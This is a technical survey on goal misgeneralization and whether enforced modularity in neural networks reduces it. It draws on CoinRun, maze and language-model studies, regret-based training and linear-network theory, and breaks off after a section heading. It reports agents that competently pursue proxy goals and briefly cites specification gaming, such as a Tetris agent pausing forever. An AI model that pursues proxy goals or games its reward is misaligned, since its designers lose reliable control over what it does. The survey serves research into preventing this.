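# Does enforced architectural modularity reduce or worsen goal misgeneralization?

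## What are goal misgeneralization and enforced modularity?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained agent keeps its abilities in new situations but acts as if it is pursuing a goal other than the one its designers trained it for. Enforced modularity is separation that a designer imposes between parts of a neural network, for instance by limiting which parts may exchange signals. If an agent's goals, skills and perceptions sat in separate parts, training might produce the right goal more reliably, or engineers might at least be able to see or remove a wrong one.

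### CoinRun and the mazes

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform video game in which the player starts at the left edge of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to play it by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that brought more of it. This training produces a policy, a function that takes in the screen image and outputs a move. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which ended the episode. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

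The researchers then put the coin at random reachable spots. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This change in the coin's placement between training and testing is a distribution shift, and the new levels are "out of distribution" because they differ systematically from those in training. The intended goal, as expressed by the reward, was to get the coin, but the agent behaved as if its goal were to go right. Going right is a proxy goal, which calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not in some new situations. A level with the coin in the middle is a distinguishing situation, because an agent that pursues the proxy there scores badly on the intended goal.

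Training on varied levels did not prevent this, because the layouts changed but the coin was always at the end of the level. The agents trained on 100,000 generated CoinRun levels, too many to memorize as sequences of moves. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agents went for it far more often at test time, and further randomization helped more.

To test how thoroughly the original agent ignored the coin, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by chance. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than that baseline implies, so the coin had a little influence. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found almost identical scores whether the coin was visible or not. In that version, agents that trained with coins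 scattered over the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in it.

Langosco and colleagues also built two maze tasks. In the first, a mouse had to reach a piece of cheese that always lay in the upper right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. This habit was harder to break than the one in CoinRun. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a proxy until that region was quite large. A plausible reason is that a mouse heading for the corner loses little reward when the cheese is only a few squares away, whereas a CoinRun agent that runs past a coin in mid-level may lose the whole reward.

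The second maze removed position as a clue by placing the training target, a yellow diagonal line, at random. At test time the maze held a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent had to choose between colour and shape. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). This is goal misgeneralization if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, but the training reward was equally compatible with seeking yellow things.

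Later work weakens the case that the 89% reflects a general preference for colour. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found that the original game shrank its images so much that lines vanished about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a cleaner maze and trained over 1,000 agents. The agents receive an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and a yellow object shows up in both the red and green grids. Much of an agent's preference depended on which grid it had learned to rely on, and training did not determine which. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents chose the line over the yellow gem, while others that differed only in the random seed of their training run still chose the gem. Reliance on a particular grid is only a partial explanation, since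 a regression based on it accounted for only a little over half the variation between agents.

The newest study of this kind, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), found the opposite preference, with shape influencing agents' choices more than colour did. Brown and Young trained maze agents to seek objects with a given colour and shape, some on one target and others on two targets in turn, and then offered them 276 different pairs of objects. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second target lacked. So which proxy an agent follows can depend on the image encoding, the random seed and the order of training, as well as on the reward.

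### What makes it a failure of goals

Talk of a network's "goal" can sound like a metaphor. Langosco and colleagues give it a testable meaning by comparing two explanations of a path τ that the policy takes through its environment. One explanation treats the policy as an agent: choose some reward function R, and ask how probable the path would be for something trying to maximize R. The other treats it as a device, a fixed rule d that turns observations into moves with no aim behind them. Averaging over all the candidates of each sort gives two probabilities:

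p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here η is the weight of each candidate before any path is observed. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agent is larger than p_device on average over its paths there, meaning that a goal explains its behaviour better than a mindless rule does. The same calculation also gives the best-fitting goal.

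The researchers tested this on a 20 by 20 grid. The method gave a 0.9999 probability of "agent" for paths that led efficiently to the target's former location, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they happened on a memorized route. Both results are correct, but the team constructed the paths by hand to represent each kind of behaviour, so the test checks the formula and not any trained network. For large environments the sums become intractable, and choosing sensible weights over all possible goals is hard. In practice, researchers judge by eye or use simpler measures. Brown and Young used one such measure, and their results support the talk of goals. They gave each object a single score per agent, and the scores predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores, although nothing in the training required choices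 that consistent.

Goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust capabilities, since otherwise it memorizes action sequences and fails when things change. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but diverges from it in the new environment. Langosco and colleagues stress that these conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and that almost every realistic task meets both. The outcome then depends mostly on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to prefer some solutions among those that fit the data. They expect agents to learn the proxy when it rests on simpler features than the intended goal or provides more frequent feedback. In another task, for example, agents collected keys that they did not need for opening chests. It also matters how rarely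 training includes situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a formal account of how much.

If the coin is always next to the right-hand wall in training, the data cannot determine whether the agent learns to seek the coin or the wall. The result then depends on inductive bias, and the network's architecture is one possible source of that bias.

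Shah and colleagues widen the definition beyond reinforcement learning to any learning system with two possible parameter settings that both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. They provisionally define a system as capable of a task if a small amount of further tuning makes it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view that behaviour as performing the task well without any further tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the system has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The system need not represent a goal internally.

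This broader definition covers language models. The researchers gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had exactly two unknowns, and the model had to ask the user for their values. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked what 6 was. It had learned a goal like "ask at least one question, then answer".

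The earlier definition did not require the system to be capable of the intended goal. This added requirement matters for modularity because it excludes agents that need a new ability, such as one that cannot perceive coins. An agent that can find coins but heads elsewhere needs only a different goal, so it is at least conceivable that changing one part of the network would fix it.

### Neighbouring failures

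A capability failure occurs when an agent in a new situation stops acting competently towards any goal. Shah and colleagues show both capability failure and goal misgeneralization in a single environment, where an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. In training, it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a capability failure. When they swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent misgeneralized its goal. It followed the partner skilfully and was penalised repeatedly, even though its inputs included its past rewards. It scored far worse than a policy that moved at random, which shows that competently pursuing the wrong goal can do more damage than acting incompetently.

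Reward misspecification, often called specification gaming, is a fault in the reward itself. For example, a well-known Tetris program learned to pause the game forever so that it would never lose. Reward misspecification can be distinguished from goal misgeneralization by the system's score on the reward that the designers actually used. A system that exploits a misspecified reward scores well on it, while a system with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly because the reward was right but the system pursues a different goal.

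Real cases can be hard to classify as either goal misgeneralization or a flawed reward. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting when asked. Perhaps its training contained few harmful questions, so that "be informative" fitted the data as well as "be informative unless it does harm". But the human raters were told to put helpfulness first, and may have rewarded such answers. Shah and colleagues leave the case open. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), which discusses language-model agents, treats both failures under one heading and warns of feedback that rewards the appearance of correctness, which is a flaw in the reward by the definitions above. It also cautions that scoring a model's intermediate reasoning steps, a method supported mainly by results on mathematics problems, has not been shown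 to catch an agent that pursues the wrong objective over a long task.

Goal misgeneralization is most closely related to shortcut learning, which researchers know best from image classifiers. A shortcut is a feature or rule that predicts the right answer in training but fails outside it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the example of a network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three features could be used to classify these pictures correctly: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and location. The network learned to use location, so it classified new pictures of the same kind perfectly but did no better than chance once the objects moved. Testing a network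 on data from the training distribution does not reveal which of the three it has learned to use.

The network in this example was fully connected, meaning that every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before. Geirhos and colleagues point out in a footnote that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken the location shortcut. The architecture would have excluded a wrong solution that the data permit. This works only if the designer knows in advance that location is irrelevant, and it leaves other shortcuts open. Convolutional classifiers, for example, rely heavily on surface texture and neglect shape. The agents of Langosco and colleagues also had convolutional layers, followed by further layers, and still learned location proxies. Their designers could hardly have made them insensitive to position, because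 a game-playing agent needs to know where things are.

What counts as a shortcut depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) first defines some input features as relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A correlation between any other feature and the answer is spurious, and a model uses a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. For a classifier of land birds and water birds, water in the background is spurious if the aim is to recognize the bird, but relevant if the aim is to classify habitats. Which features are spurious in the maze with the yellow gem also depends on the intended task.

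Shah and colleagues are willing to treat shortcut learning in a classifier as goal misgeneralization, so that a network that calls any dog in snow a wolf has the "goal" of detecting snow. Langosco and colleagues are more reserved, because it is hard to separate capability from goal in a classifier. In an agent, it is easier to separate knowledge of how the environment works from what the agent seeks. An agent can also have a shortcut in more than one place. The shortcut can be in perception, as when a maze agent detects its target through one colour channel, or in what the agent seeks, as when a CoinRun agent heads right. A boundary between modules that helps with one of these may not help with the other.

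### Structure, function and the means of enforcement

*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) cites a definition of a modular network as one that breaks down into composable subnetworks that can operate independently. The paper separates two properties that this definition combines. Structural modularity is the degree to which connections are denser within groups of units than between them. Functional specialization is the degree to which each part of the trained network does a distinct job. Designers can impose structural modularity directly, but doing so doesn't guarantee functional specialization. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), even networks with strongly separated wiring often showed only weak specialization.

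In their survey *Modular Deep Learning* (2023), Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues report that a monolithic network, one with no imposed division, can also develop clusters of units with distinct roles during ordinary training. They add that such networks tend not to reuse the same cluster for similar subtasks, which is one reason researchers impose modules deliberately.

The most direct way to enforce modularity is fixed wiring, in which the designer decides how many modules there are and what each one receives. Béna and Goodman, for example, gave each of two subnetworks its own handwritten digit as input. If experts know which module should handle which task, they can also assign the tasks by hand, such as one module per language in a translation system.

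A learned router can replace the hand assignment. In a mixture of experts, the best-known design of this kind, a small network either chooses among several subnetworks, called experts, for each input (hard routing) or blends all of their outputs according to continuous scores (soft routing). The designer can guarantee that the experts are separate but not what each will learn. Routers can also fail by module collapse, in which they rely almost entirely on a few modules.

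Bottlenecks limit how much information passes between parts. In the digit task, the network had to return one of two digits, depending on whether they were both odd or both even. Each subnetwork therefore needed only one bit of information about the other's digit, whether it was odd or even, so the researchers could reduce the links between the subnetworks to one connection in each direction.

Penalties are a gentler way to enforce modularity. The designer adds a penalty to the training objective, and training finds an arrangement of the network that keeps it low. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), an early example, adding a term that favours separable clusters reduced accuracy only a little. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) gave every unit of a game-playing policy a position in space and penalized strong connections more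 over long distances. Separate modules emerged for horizontal and vertical movement, and for depth in a three-dimensional version, with a moderate loss of reward. Designers can also penalize the information that two groups of units share. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, the groups specialized under such a penalty on a memory task with two independent channels, but stayed mixed without it.

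Gradient masks can restrict which parts of a network learn from which data, without changing the network's wiring. Networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how every connection should change for each example. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies those changes by weights that depend on the example. A weight of 1 lets the update through, and a weight of 0 blocks it. The network still uses all its parts as usual when it runs. The separation is in what each part has learned, and the designer knows in advance where to look for it.

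### Four ways to divide a system

These methods keep parts separate but do not specify what the parts should be. The literature contains at least four ways to choose the parts, and the CoinRun agent shows why they may affect goal misgeneralization differently.

Engineers could divide an agent's network by input factor or object, with one part tracking the coin and another tracking the agent's progress along the level. In training, both parts would predict reward equally well, so a policy that used only the position part would lose nothing. Dividing the network this way does not ensure that the agent learns the right goal, though it might make it easier to see which goal the agent has learned. A goal may also spread across several parts. In one task from Soligo and colleagues, the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys, and both movement modules kept using the key's identity however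 strong the penalty became.

A division by skill would give the agent separate parts for running, jumping and dodging. Hierarchical reinforcement learning takes this approach, with agents that combine reusable sub-policies called options. The hope is that old skills will combine well in new situations. But robust capability is one of the two conditions for goal misgeneralization, so this kind of modularity, if it succeeds, could turn capability failures into goal failures. An agent that would have fallen into a pit in an unfamiliar level might instead reach the right-hand wall without the coin.

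Dividing an agent by role separates the world model, which predicts what will happen next, the value estimate, which rates how good a situation is, and the policy, which picks the moves. This comes closest to giving the goal its own module, and a designer might replace the value module while keeping everything else. But the value module still learns from rewards that always arrived at the right-hand end of the level, so it can learn the proxy as easily as a monolithic network would. In the original CoinRun agents, the policy and value estimate shared most of their perceptual layers but learned different proxies.

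The last division separates wanted from unwanted behaviour and confines the unwanted kind to a part that engineers can later delete. It does not try to stop the network from learning a wrong goal. During training, someone must identify which experience belongs to the unwanted part. For CoinRun, that requires levels where the coin is not at the right-hand end, and placing the coin at random in 2% of levels already fixed much of the problem without any modules. To be useful, confinement therefore has to work where such examples are too few, or their labels too incomplete, for ordinary training to fix the problem. Cloud and colleagues claim this advantage for gradient masks.

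## Can architecture decide the goal when training cannot tell it from a proxy?

Unlike placing the coin at random in some CoinRun levels, a modular design does not change the training data, so it can affect which goal an agent learns only when the reward fits more than one goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives the clearest account of when that happens, with two theorems and a set of maze experiments.

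### What the reward can settle

The researchers classify levels by whether training in them can penalize the proxy. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal scores more than C below the best possible score on the intended goal, where scores run from 0 to 1. It doesn't matter whether a level penalizes cheese-seekers on the proxy's score, because nobody trains on that score.

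In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, a small share α of training levels distinguish the goal from the proxy, while a larger share β of deployment levels do. The worrying case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

Standard reinforcement learning aims for the highest average score over the training levels. Because real training is finite, the analysis assumes that it returns some policy whose average is within a tolerance ε of the best. Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, at least one of these policies is optimal for the proxy in deployment but scores more than βC below the best possible on the intended goal.

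Suppose 1% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, the tolerance is 0.02, and C is 0.8. Suppose also that a policy pursues the proxy everywhere and loses more than 0.8 on each distinguishing level. It loses nothing on the other 99% of training levels and at most the whole score of 1 on the distinguishing 1%, so its average training loss is at most 0.01. That is within the tolerance, so an engineer who looked only at training scores would have no reason to reject the policy. In deployment, its average loss is more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

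By the same arithmetic, extra data that raised α to 2.5% would exclude this policy, because its training loss is more than 0.8α. A policy that goes wrong on only some of the distinguishing levels could still pass.

Theorem 2 concerns a different training objective, minimax expected regret. Regret is the gap between a policy's score on a level and the best score any policy could get there. An adversary picks the levels where the policy's regret is greatest, and the policy is trained to minimize that regret. Any policy within ε of the best on this measure is also within ε of optimal in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. With ε = 0.02, the loss in deployment is at most 0.02, whereas it could exceed 0.72 under the earlier objective.

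A policy that can see which level it is in could, in principle, play every level optimally, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero therefore has regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the deployment mix. This guarantee holds only if the deployment levels belong to the space the adversary draws from and the reward is reliable in rare levels. It weakens if the adversary is imperfect or the agent cannot see the whole level.

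### The maze experiments

The experiments used three mazes on a 15 by 15 grid to test this. In the first, a mouse seeks cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese usually shares a square with a dish. The third has keys and chests. Most of its training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, but the distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wastes time. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and the agents were tested only on distinguishing levels.

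Domain randomization, the standard method, draws training levels at random from a fixed mix. In the corner maze and the key maze, agents trained this way misgeneralized unless about 10% or more of the levels distinguished the goal from the proxy. In the dish maze, 1% was enough. The share needed therefore varies by environment, and the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general threshold.

The regret-based methods store levels on which the agent seems to do much worse than it could, and train on those. In the corner maze, all of them produced the intended behaviour at a 1% share, and some at lower shares, while domain randomization needed 10%. The most flexible method, ACCEL, also edits stored levels to make variants. Given the exact best score for each level, ACCEL was robust in all three mazes at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

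ACCEL's results were weaker without those exact scores, when it had to estimate the best possible score on a level from the highest the agent had ever reached there. In the key maze, agents seldom reached a high score on distinguishing levels by chance, so the estimates were poor and ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. When training began with no distinguishing levels, ACCEL could succeed only if its edits could create some.

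All these agents used the same kind of convolutional network, modelled on that of Langosco and colleagues. The reduction from 10% to 1% or less came entirely from the choice of training levels.

### Excluding a goal or making it less likely

Theorem 1 shows that at least one of the acceptable policies is bad. It does not give the probability that training will find that policy, and the paper does not model inductive bias. Architecture could make a difference here, either by making the network unable to represent the bad policy or by making training less likely to reach it.

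The stronger remedy is to make the network unable to express a policy that pursues the proxy, because the proof fails without such a policy. For example, an agent that plays Pong without any input about the opponent's paddle cannot learn to steer by that paddle. Splitting a network into parts does not by itself rule out such a policy, and a design that still allows one can only change how likely the agent is to learn it.

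*On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) shows how exact an exclusion has to be. The network receives each item's features, such as size, shape and colour, and a code unique to that item. It has to output some of the features and an identity code. It could work out the output features from the input features, which would carry over to new items, or from the input identity code, which would not. Both methods fit the training data.

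Jarvis and colleagues solved the equations of learning exactly for linear networks trained from small random weights. A dense, monolithic network ends up using both kinds of input for every dataset in the family they studied. One case they plotted has three binary features and three copies of the identity code. Their equations imply that after training on all eight items, the features supply 8/11 (about 73%) of the correct feature output and the identity code supplies the rest.

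They then gave each kind of output its own hidden layer. This helped somewhat, but the module for feature outputs still received the identity code and still used it. It learned the general rule only when its inputs were limited to the features. This is the same change as removing the opponent's paddle from Pong, applied to one module at a time. The module cannot implement the wrong solution because it never receives the input that solution depends on.

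Such a division requires someone to know which input is misleading. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module that is supposed to detect red. If many of its training images contain a Ferrari logo, the module will learn to rely partly on the logo. Identifying the misleading input is even harder for an agent's goal, because the agent may use the same input both to pursue the proxy and to act competently, as it does with position in CoinRun.

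### A two-feature example

If both features stay available, the outcome depends on how fast the network learns each one. The following calculation, an original illustration and not a published result, compares a fully connected network with one that has a separate path for each feature.

Let the correct answer z be +1 or −1. The network receives a core feature, which stands for the intended goal and equals 1 × z, and a proxy feature, which equals 3 × z. The multipliers are the features' strengths, s_c = 1 and s_p = 3. In training the two features always agree. Both networks are linear, so each one's output is a weighted sum of the features with overall weights w_c and w_p. The core contributes w_c s_c to the correct output and the proxy contributes w_p s_p. The remaining error is

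r = 1 − w_c s_c − w_p s_p

Training stops when r reaches zero. Any split between the two contributions achieves that, so the data cannot determine the split.

In the fully connected network, every hidden unit receives both features. Gradient descent changes a unit's incoming weights in proportion to its inputs, and the inputs are always in the ratio 1 to 3. If the initial weights are small enough to ignore, the learned weights have the same ratio, so w_c = k and w_p = 3k for some k. Setting the error to zero gives

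1 × k + 3 × 3k = 10k = 1

Hence k = 0.1. The core supplies 10% of the output and the proxy supplies 90%. Their contributions are proportional to the squares of their strengths.

In the separated network, each feature passes through its own hidden unit, and the paths meet only at the output, where the network adds them. Path i has an overall weight a_i, the product of the weight into its hidden unit and the weight out of it. Suppose those two weights start equal, so that each is √a_i. Gradient descent changes each at the rate √a_i s_i r, and the product rule gives

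da_i/dt = 2 a_i s_i r

The a_i on the right-hand side makes growth compound. Dividing by it gives d(ln a_i)/dt = 2 s_i r. Both paths share the same r, so the logarithm of the proxy's weight always grows three times as fast as that of the core's. By the time the core path has grown by a factor g, the proxy path has grown by g³. If both start at 0.001, training ends when

0.001 g + 3 × 0.001 g³ = 1

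The solution is g ≈ 6.92. The core therefore supplies about 0.7% of the output, and the proxy supplies the other 99.3%. Separation has reduced the core's share by a factor of about 14.

If the core instead has strength 3 and the proxy 1, the fully connected network gives the core 90% of the output, and the separated network gives it 99.3%. If the strengths are equal, both networks split the output evenly between the two features. Separation amplifies whichever feature the network learns faster, so it helps when that feature is the core and hurts when it is the proxy.

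| | Core's share, fully connected | Core's share, separate paths |
|---|---|---|
| Core 1, proxy 3 | 10% | 0.7% |
| Equal strengths | 50% | 50% |
| Core 3, proxy 1 | 90% | 99.3% |

In this example, separation does not change whether the goal or the proxy dominates. If the proxy reverses its sign and the goal does not, the first pair of strengths gives an output of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 from the fully connected network and about −0.99 from the separated one. Both outputs are wrong. The difference matters more if the proxy disappears, as when a familiar landmark is missing, because the fully connected network still responds weakly in the right direction while the separated one hardly responds.

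The size of the effect depends heavily on the initial weights. The core's share falls to about 0.007% if the paths start at one millionth, but it is about 14% if they start at 0.1, and most of that 14% was there before training began. The example has only two features and no nonlinear units, and it involves making a prediction, whereas a real agent would have to choose actions.

### How far the example generalizes

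The dependence on initial weights is a known property of networks with separate paths. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) showed that the scale of the initial weights controls which solution gradient descent favours among those that fit the data. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) reports that in diagonal linear networks, which give every input its own path, training favours the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights when the initial weights are very large, and the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights when they are extremely small.

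In the two-feature example, these rules give different answers. Among the solutions to w_c + 3w_p = 1, the fully connected network finds the one with the smallest sum of squares, w_c = 0.1 and w_p = 0.3. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values puts all the weight on the proxy, and the separated network approaches it as its initial weights shrink. Widening such a network has the same effect as enlarging its initial weights, so wide modules may show less of the amplification. For classifiers, however, long enough training leads even large initial weights to the solution that small ones give.

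A monolithic network can also end up relying almost wholly on the proxy when the intended goal is harder to compute. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer nonlinear network. The true answer is the exclusive-or of two inputs, which no linear rule can compute, while a spurious feature predicts the answer linearly. During training, the spurious feature eventually suppresses the true one. At the maximum spurious correlation, the spurious feature always dominates.

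Networks with separate streams for different sensors have a similar weakness. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) examines designs that merge the streams only near the output. In its toy example, the network quickly learned one sensor's signal even though the other contributed more to reducing the error. The dataset was designed to produce this effect, so the example shows that the failure can occur but not how often.

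### When the faster path is the better one

The theory of gated networks gives more reason for hope. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studies linear networks in which gates switch paths on and off for each example. The gates let the network compute nonlinear functions while keeping the mathematics of each path simple. In the paper's main task, the network receives a signal at one of M input banks, transforms it, and sends it to one of M output banks. The network trains on only some of the M² possible routes.

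Two solutions fit the training data equally well. The network could build a dedicated path for each trained route, which would be useless for other routes, or send all routes through one shared hidden layer. The shared solution learns faster because every trained route updates the shared layer, while a dedicated path learns only from its own route. Once the shared solution has removed the error, the dedicated paths have nothing left to learn from. Saxe and colleagues call this competition a neural race.

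In their simulations, the network reliably learned the shared solution when trained on about 40% of the routes, and it then handled routes it had never seen. They found nearly the same threshold on image tasks, with 10,000 combinations of transformations applied to handwritten digits and 1,600 applied to small photographs. Small initial weights were essential, as in the two-path example. Networks with large initial weights performed well on trained routes but failed on new ones.

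As in the two-feature example, paths compete to reduce a common error, and the path that learns fastest reduces most of it. In their theory too, a path learns faster when its input correlates more strongly with the output, other things being equal. The theory adds that a path also learns faster when more tasks use it. If many tasks share one intended goal, and each proxy works in only a few of them, this should favour the intended goal. In CoinRun, however, going right works in every training level, so a path for going right would receive updates from all of them, just as a path for seeking the coin would.

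Saxe and colleagues also set the gates by hand, so their results show what a well-chosen arrangement of paths can do, but not how a network would learn one.

### Changing the strengths

An architecture can also affect how fast a network learns a feature. Convolutional layers, for example, make some visual patterns easier to learn than others. Brown and Young's work on maze agents gives some evidence that such differences shape goals. They built a model to predict what an agent would seek. In the model, each colour and shape has a learned value and a salience, which governs how quickly that value grows. One set of 57 fitted numbers described 298 agents well, although each agent's network had 4.8 million parameters.

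The model reproduces the fully connected case above. If an agent starts with no values and trains on an object whose colour has salience 1 and whose shape has salience 3, the colour gets 10% of the total value and the shape 90%. The agents also showed the competition that drives the neural race. When the targets of two successive training stages shared a feature, agents came to value the second target's other feature much less than they would have without the overlap, because the shared feature already led them to the target and left little to learn.

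If a designer could make the intended goal's features more salient, the network would be more likely to learn that goal, whether or not it was modular. But Brown and Young tested only one convolutional architecture, so we can't tell from their results how dividing it into modules would change the salience of those features.

### Training diversity compared with architecture

More varied training works differently, by changing which solutions fit the data. If a small share α of the examples in the two-feature problem reverse the proxy, relying on the core alone becomes the only solution with no error, for both networks. The best solution that uses only the proxy has a mean squared error of about 4α. With 1% of such examples, that is 0.04, compared with 1 before training. Training that runs long enough will remove this error, but training that tolerates an error of 0.05 may stop while the network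 still relies on the proxy. Theorem 1 describes this gap, and regret-based training narrows it by showing the agent more of the examples that distinguish the goal from the proxy.

Diverse training data may help even if it breaks the correlation between the proxy and the goal in only some examples. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut becomes easier to learn as its correlation with the true label rises, so weakening that correlation should make the proxy harder to learn.

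Regret-based training does not require anyone to identify the proxy in advance, because a large gap in the score is enough to flag a level. But it does require a way to generate situations that distinguish the goal from the proxy, and a reward that can be trusted in those situations. An architecture that excludes the proxy requires neither, but its designer has to know what the proxy is and be able to do without the inputs behind it. An architecture that only makes the proxy less likely to be learned requires less knowledge but offers no guarantee. On present evidence, diverse training is the better first choice wherever engineers can generate the right situations, and the case for relying on architecture is strongest when they can't.

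### Why a network may not find the right division itself

The two-path example and the modules of Jarvis and colleagues start with the features already in separate inputs. An agent that sees pixels has to extract the features first. It might learn a disentangled representation without anyone labelling the underlying factors. In such a representation, each learned variable follows a single factor, such as an object's colour or position.

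Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a limit on this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. If two or more independent factors generate the data, there are infinitely many ways to transform them into new variables that have the same joint distribution, even though every new variable depends on every original factor. A process driven by the new variables can generate the same observations. A representation that separates one set of variables must therefore mix the other, and a method that sees only observations cannot tell which set is the real one.

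If two variables are independent and standard normal, their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are also independent and standard normal, but each depends on both originals. Locatello and colleagues showed that similar constructions exist for any distribution in which the factors are independent and have a density, including distributions that a rotation would change.

The theorem shows that, without assumptions about both the model and the data, no method can be guaranteed to recover the true factors of every such process from observations alone. A method may still succeed on real data whose structure suits its inductive bias, and the theorem does not cover methods that use labels or known relations between examples.

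Experiments by Locatello and colleagues suggest that such success is hard to rely on. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without the true labels. They also found no evidence that disentanglement reduced the data needed for later tasks.

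The theorem does not cover agents trained by reinforcement learning, because their reward provides some supervision. In the original CoinRun levels, though, the reward does not distinguish the coin from the end wall. The theorem also assumes independent factors, but in these levels the coin and the wall are perfectly correlated. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for dependent factors but did not prove one.

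## Does a modular architecture produce specialized parts?

Dividing an agent into modules can only affect its goal if the modules do different jobs. If every module in a CoinRun agent both looked for the coin and headed right, the boundaries would not change what the agent learned, and engineers would gain nothing by inspecting or deleting one module. This seems to be a real risk, since Béna and Goodman's networks often specialized only weakly even though their wiring was strongly separated. The cleanest tests of specialization use artificial tasks, because the researchers know in advance what the jobs are.

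### A benchmark with a known answer

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, generated data from a set of rules. In the simplest version, each example consists of two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c for the rule that applies. Each rule has its own pair of coefficients:

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

The network receives x₁, x₂ and c, and has to output y (regression) or only its sign (classification). Other versions of the task use sequences, with rules suited to attention networks or recurrent networks. The number of rules, R, ranges from 2 to 32. Every modular network has exactly R modules, so it is always possible for each rule to have its own module.

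The researchers compared four designs of roughly equal size. The three modular designs each output a weighted sum of their modules' answers, but they differ in what sets the weights.

- The monolithic network has no modules.
- With learned routing, each module outputs an answer and a confidence score, and the scores determine the weights.
- With label-only routing, a small network sets the weights from the rule label alone, so x₁ and x₂ cannot influence the choice of module.
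- With ideal routing, the researchers give the matching module a weight of 1 and all the others 0. The modules still have to learn the rules, but not who does what.

With enough capacity, a network with learned routing can compute anything that one with ideal routing can, and a monolithic network can compute anything that either can. If learned routing does worse, training did not find a better solution that the architecture allows.

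Two things can go wrong, and the benchmark measures them separately. Let p(m) be the average weight that module m receives. If all rules are equally common, each module should receive 1/R. Worst-case collapse is

C = 1 − R × min p(m)

which is 0 when all modules do equal work and 1 when at least one is idle. One of the specialization measures uses the mutual information I(m; r), the amount of information that the choice of module gives about the rule:

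S = 1 − I(m; r) / log R

This is 0 for perfect specialization and 1 when the choice of module has nothing to do with the rule.

Suppose there are four rules and four modules, and one module is unused while another handles two rules. Then C is 1. The mutual information is 1.5 bits out of a possible 2, so S is 0.25. A router that picks modules at random gets C = 0 and S = 1. Using every module therefore does not ensure that they have distinct functions. Load balancing, a common remedy for module collapse in large mixtures of experts, adds a training term that rewards even use, so it addresses C but not necessarily S.

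### How far learned routing falls short

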